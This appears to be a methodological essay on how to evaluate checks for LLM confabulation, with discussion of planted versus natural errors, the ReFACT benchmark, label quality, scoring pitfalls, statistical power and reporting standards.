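Researchers often plant errors because natural ones are hard to collect. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* explains that natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models and take a lot of work to label. If one claim in ten is confabulated, a team has to label about 1,000 claims to find 100 confabulated ones. Fan and colleagues' two annotators needed about ten hours for 120 claims, so at that pace 1,000 claims would take each of them more than 80 hours.

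Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, use the term "semi-natural" for a middle way, in which the model makes the errors itself but under conditions that provoke them, such as a question without the text needed to answer it. The resulting set over-represents the kinds of error those conditions provoke.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, ran the same detectors on one set of planted errors and three sets of natural ones. The detectors always had the document that the answer should have followed. The planted errors come from HaluEval, whose makers told ChatGPT to write wrong answers. The table compares a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a small Mistral model that the team trained on labelled examples from each set. The balanced accuracies were calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. All figures are percentages.

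| | Claude: F1 | Claude: balanced accuracy | Trained Mistral: F1 | Trained Mistral: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (planted) | 82.5 | 81.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| RAGTruth (natural) | 61.7 | 82.5 | 67.1 | 80.7 |
| Dolly (natural) | 65.1 | 69.2 | – | – |
| TRIVIA+ (natural) | 69.4 | 76.6 | 66.3 | 73.7 |

Balanced accuracy is a better measure than F1 for comparing detectors across these datasets, because F1 falls when bad answers become rarer, even if the check works just as well. Only about 18% of the RAGTruth answers were bad, compared with half of the HaluEval ones. Both detectors had far lower F1 scores on natural errors, but by balanced accuracy Claude did as well on RAGTruth as on HaluEval and 5 to 12 points worse on the other two sets, while the trained model lost 19 to 26 points. The trained model had probably learned to recognise how ChatGPT writes a deliberate error.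 Length may have been one clue, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that HaluEval's wrong answers tend to be longer.

Training on planted errors can still be useful. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on errors that a language model had planted in reviews of scientific papers. They then ran it on 1,161 real reviews, and it flagged all 20 of the genuine errors that annotators had found. With so few errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 83%. The false-alarm rate was 22.1%. If that refers to whole reviews, the model wrongly flagged about 250 of them, and only one flag in 14 was right. The 20 errors were also made by human reviewers rather than by a language model.

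*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) used 400 real conversations that people had with chatbots in 2023 to study natural errors. Annotators found a hallucination in 251 of the 800 answers. In 85 of these, the answer conflicted with the user's request, for example by answering a different question, so about a third of the "hallucinations" weren't invented facts. The best of six models had an F1 of 64%, and no panel beat it. The annotators reached 74% when scored against one another in the same way, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

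A comparison of the four checks should therefore use mainly natural confabulations. Planted errors are a useful supplement because they let an experimenter vary one thing at a time. Liu, Rao and colleagues used them this way to expose models that check only the most prominent part of a claim. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of optimisation problems that language models turn into mathematics and code, uses both kinds. It has a clean set, a set with one planted error per item, and a natural set of 6,292 outputs from 13 models. Many of the natural outputs contain several overlapping errors, which a set with one error per item can't represent.

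### A worked case: ReFACT

Wang and colleagues presented ReFACT, their benchmark of scientific confabulation, in March 2026 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. They made its errors in four steps:

1. They collected 10,282 questions and answers from the Reddit forum r/AskScience, keeping only well-rated questions and the top-scoring answer to each.
2. Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, picked a fact in the answer and made it false, either by negating the sentence or by swapping a key term, as in the change from "your DNA" to "your RNA".
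3. For the swaps, another program removed replacements that meant the same as the original.
4. Human annotators kept an altered answer only if it was coherent, scientifically wrong and marked in the right place.

In one batch of 400, only 58% of the negations and 57% of the swaps passed the last step. A team that skipped it would have labelled many true or garbled sentences as confabulations. The final set has 1,001 items. Three annotators all reviewed a sample of 100 and agreed 73% of the time.

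The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a model judges whether an answer contains an error, or which of two answers does. In the second, it marks the error. In the third, it is given the location of a swapped term and has to restore the original. GPT-4o was right 67% of the time on single answers and 60% on pairs. It located 66% of the negations but only 47% of the swaps, and restored 28% of the swapped terms. The correction score may be too low because only exact matches count, so "DNA" gets no credit when the original is "your DNA".

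Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing two answers is harder than judging one, because GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.67 on single answers to 0.53 on pairs. However, the two scores appear to be calculated differently. The single-answer F1 covers only the altered answers, while the F1 for pairs seems to be an average over altered and unaltered answers. Accuracy fell less, and for one model, Gemma-3-12B, it rose from 65% to 71%.

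The finding about location matters more for comparing checks. Wang and colleagues classified 5,826 wrong locations that seven openly available models had marked when looking for swapped terms. About 61% were unrelated in meaning to the error, and nine in ten shared no characters with it. The 70-billion-parameter model was only slightly better in this respect than the smallest ones. The researchers attribute this to models picking out prominent terms instead of the actual error. The models clearly marked the wrong places, but prominence is less clearly the reason, because technical terms and names account for only about 21% of the wrong locations, and generic phrases for 35%.

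A yes-or-no score gives full credit to a model that flags an altered answer for the wrong reason. A fair comparison should therefore require each check to mark what is wrong, and should score the location separately. The rule for deciding whether a mark matches an error also needs care. ReFACT counts a match only if the overlap between the marked text and the error is at least half of the text they cover together. Belikova and Rykov tested a looser rule that accepts any mark inside the error, and found that a check could get a perfect score by marking one character of each error.

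Even carefully planted errors may differ from real confabulations in several ways:

- People wrote the rest of each ReFACT answer, and the planted error is usually a single detail. A model that invents a court case also invents a court and a date to go with it.
- The original answers are public, so a model may have seen the correct version in training. An invented case has no correct version to remember.
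- The judge didn't make the error itself. ReFACT can't measure how often a self-audit approves something that the same model found plausible enough to write.
- One model planted all the errors. Gemma-3-27B, from the same family, had the highest accuracy on single answers (71%). That may be a coincidence, but it is safer to plant errors with a model that isn't in the comparison. Lin and colleagues also tested their detectors on errors planted by two other models, and F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average.

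### Who decides which claims are false?

A few wrong labels can badly distort a catch rate. If annotators mislabel 2% of the correct claims in the usual batch of 100 confabulated and 900 correct claims, 118 claims will be labelled confabulated. A perfect check would then appear to catch only 85% of them.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues rechecked the labels of two well-known sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash first judged every summary. A summary became a candidate for review if the two models and the original label didn't all agree. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 in SummEval. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval.

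With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The gap between the models grew from under two points to six, so faulty labels can also distort the measured gap between two checks. The SummEval gains were smaller and partly estimated, because the team assumed that the 142 unreviewed cases would turn out like the reviewed ones.

The true gains are probably smaller than these. The reviewers saw the models' verdicts and reasons before deciding, which may have influenced them. If they still disagreed after discussion, a vote of five labels decided the case, two of which came from the models being tested. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which the models and the original label agreed. All three could be wrong there, and correcting those labels would lower the models' scores. A sounder procedure would hide the checks' verdicts from the reviewers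 and have them also review a random sample of the agreed cases.

Having several people label each claim also helps. In Chen and colleagues' project, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, compared with 89% when two agreed. For part of the data, two annotators labeled each sentence, and up to four more labeled it if the first two disagreed.

Using a model to label the claims is quicker but can make the test circular. Suppose Claude invents a court case, later labels the citation as correct because it looks plausible, and then approves it in a self-audit. The test would count that approval as correct. It would therefore leave out errors that the model believes, which are the ones a self-audit is likely to miss.

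The effect can be large. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a Claude judge given a few worked examples led a trained Mistral model by 22 F1 points when a language model wrote the labels, but by 3 points when humans did. Claude scored 0.93 against the model's labels and 0.69 against the human ones, while Mistral scored 0.71 and 0.66. The labelling model was apparently the same Claude judge without the examples. Human annotators should label the claims, or at least a random sample large enough to measure the labelling model's errors, and the labelling model should not be one of the judges.

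### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Many studies of question answering judge answers automatically by measuring how much their wording overlaps with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, and a common rule counts any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. Suppose the question is which country has fado as its national music, and the reference answer is "Portugal". The reply "Fado is the national music of Portugal" is correct, but only one of its seven words matches the reference. It scores 2 × (1/7 × 1) / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25, so the rule counts it as a hallucination.

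*The Illusion of Progress* re-evaluated six detectors, using GPT-4o-mini instead of ROUGE to decide which answers were right. People also labelled 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. When ROUGE marked an answer as wrong, people agreed 40% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Switching to GPT-4o-mini changed some results greatly. On one question set, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's own words were, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower figure. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy changed less, with its average AUROC for the same model falling from 0.782 to 0.712.

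Answer length explains some of the inflated scores. Long answers get low ROUGE scores whether or not they are true, so a detector that responds to length appears to detect errors. Length also has some value as a warning sign. With GPT-4o-mini's labels, the average length of ten answers had an AUROC of about 0.72 for both models tested, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Any comparison should include a simple baseline such as answer length, because a check that can't beat it has little value.

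The study counts a refusal as a hallucination. That is the wrong choice for confabulated claims, because an answer of "I don't know" contains nothing invented. The comparison also needs a rule for whether "not found" counts as a flag. Suppose a document check contradicts 10 of 100 confabulated claims and finds nothing on another 75. Of 900 correct claims, it contradicts 5 and finds nothing on 200. If "not found" counts as a flag, the catch rate is 85% and the false-alarm rate is 23%. If it doesn't, the rates are 10% and 0.6%.

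### Giving every check the same chance

All the checks should use the same fixed list of claims. Belikova and Rykov point out that if each check splits the text into claims itself, the splitting becomes part of the check and changes how many claims it has to judge. A check could then score higher by not extracting the difficult claims.

A self-audit requires claims that the model itself wrote, so the claims should come from ordinary answers by several models, with the full conversations saved. The design below uses the fresh session as the reference, so that the other checks differ from it as little as possible.

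| Check | Judge | What the judge receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh-session critique | The model that wrote the text | The text and the claim |
| Self-audit | The model that wrote the text | The same, within the original conversation |
| Panel | Three other models | The text and the claim |
| Document check | The model that wrote the text | The text, the claim and retrieved passages |

Only the document check should have access to the web, and its search should exclude pages that contain the answer key. A panel has three judges, so it should be compared with a vote of three fresh sessions. If the conversation contains files from the user, a second version of the fresh session should receive them too, because otherwise the self-audit may win only because it had the files. Giving the panel the passages retrieved by the document check would show whether several judges use them better than one.

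Catch rates are comparable only at similar false-alarm rates. If a panel catches 80% of confabulated claims and wrongly flags 25% of correct ones, while a self-audit catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%, the panel may catch more only because it flags more claims overall. The experimenter can use a separate set of claims to raise the panel's threshold for flagging until it also flags 10% of correct claims, and then compare the catch rates. If a check answers only yes or no, the experimenter can repeat it and adjust the number of objections needed to flag a claim. If the budget matters more, the experimenter can instead give each check the same amount of money or computation. Either way, the settings should be final before the test begins, as they were for GauntletScore.

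Each check should also run several times, because a single run can mislead, as it did in the first version of Song's Cross-Context Review.

### How many claims are enough?

Suppose a check catches 70 of 100 confabulated claims. If the claims are independent, the 95% interval around the catch rate is

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} = 0.70 \pm 0.09$$

or 61% to 79%. Repeating the check on the same claims averages out variation between runs, but it doesn't narrow this interval much, because another 100 claims might be easier or harder.

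Claims from the same answer usually aren't independent. If a model knows nothing about a subject, it may invent ten details in one answer, and a check may catch all of them or none. Kohli's formula for the effective votes of a panel applies here too, with the claims in one answer in place of the judges. Suppose there are 100 claims, ten to an answer, and the check's results on claims from the same answer have a correlation of 0.2. The sample then gives only as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 36 independent claims, and the interval widens to ±15 points, or 55% to 85%. Taking two claims from each of 50 answers would raise the 36 to 83, so it is better to spread the labeled claims over many answers.

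When two checks judge the same claims, the analysis should compare them claim by claim. Suppose check A catches 70 of the 100 and check B catches 78:

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 65 | 5 |
| A misses | 13 | 17 |

Only the 18 claims on which the checks differ help to decide which is better. B is right on 13 of them and A on 5. If the checks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time, so an eight-point lead on 100 claims is not strong evidence. The 95% interval for the difference is about ±8 points. Treating the two results as if they came from different claims would needlessly widen it to ±12.

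These intervals also assume independent claims. The bootstrap is a simple way to allow for clusters of claims from the same answer. A program draws whole answers at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, then recalculates the difference between the checks. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each answer keeps all its claims and every check's verdicts on them, which preserves both the clusters and the pairing.

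Comparing every pair of the four checks takes six tests. If the checks were equally good and the tests were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of finding at least one significant difference at the usual 5% level. The experimenter should choose the one or two comparisons that matter before seeing any results.

### From flags to a confabulation rate

A study may also use a check to estimate how often a model confabulates. The flagged share, f, includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If c is the catch rate, a the false-alarm rate and π the true share of confabulated claims, then f = cπ + a(1 − π), and therefore

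$$\pi = \frac{f - a}{c - a}$$

The example check from the first section flags 16% of claims, with a 70% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate, which gives (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 10%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and add an interval that allows for uncertainty in the catch and false-alarm rates. That uncertainty can be large. Suppose people label 100 confabulated and 100 correct claims to measure the two rates, and the check then flags 16% of 1,000 new claims. The basic version of Lee and colleagues' formula gives a corrected rate of 10% ± 10 points. With 900 labelled correct claims instead of 100, the margin falls to ± 5 points. When confabulations are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate,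 so most of the labelling effort should go into correct claims.

The correction also fails if the error rates were measured on a different model's output. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large, used as the judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them. Anyone comparing confabulation rates between models therefore has to measure the check's errors separately for each model. If c and a are close together, the check is too weak for any correction to be reliable.

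### What a report must state

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the results. Wang and colleagues' table, for instance, gives Gemma-3-27B a score of 24% on the correction task, while their text gives 44%, and only the raw outputs could settle which is right. A report on a comparison should state:

- where the claims came from, which model wrote them, whether the errors were natural or planted, and how many claims came from each answer;
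- who labelled the claims, what they could see, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements;
- the exact version of every model, the dates of all runs and searches, the settings and the full prompts;
- what each check could see, including files, web access and the indexes it searched;
- how the experimenters chose the cut-offs, and what each check cost;
- catch rates and false-alarm rates with intervals that allow for clusters, the results of every run, and the paired differences;
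- how they counted "not found", refusals, "unsure" and unreadable replies;
- every excluded claim or run, the reason, and the result with it included;
- where to find the raw outputs and each check's verdict on every claim.
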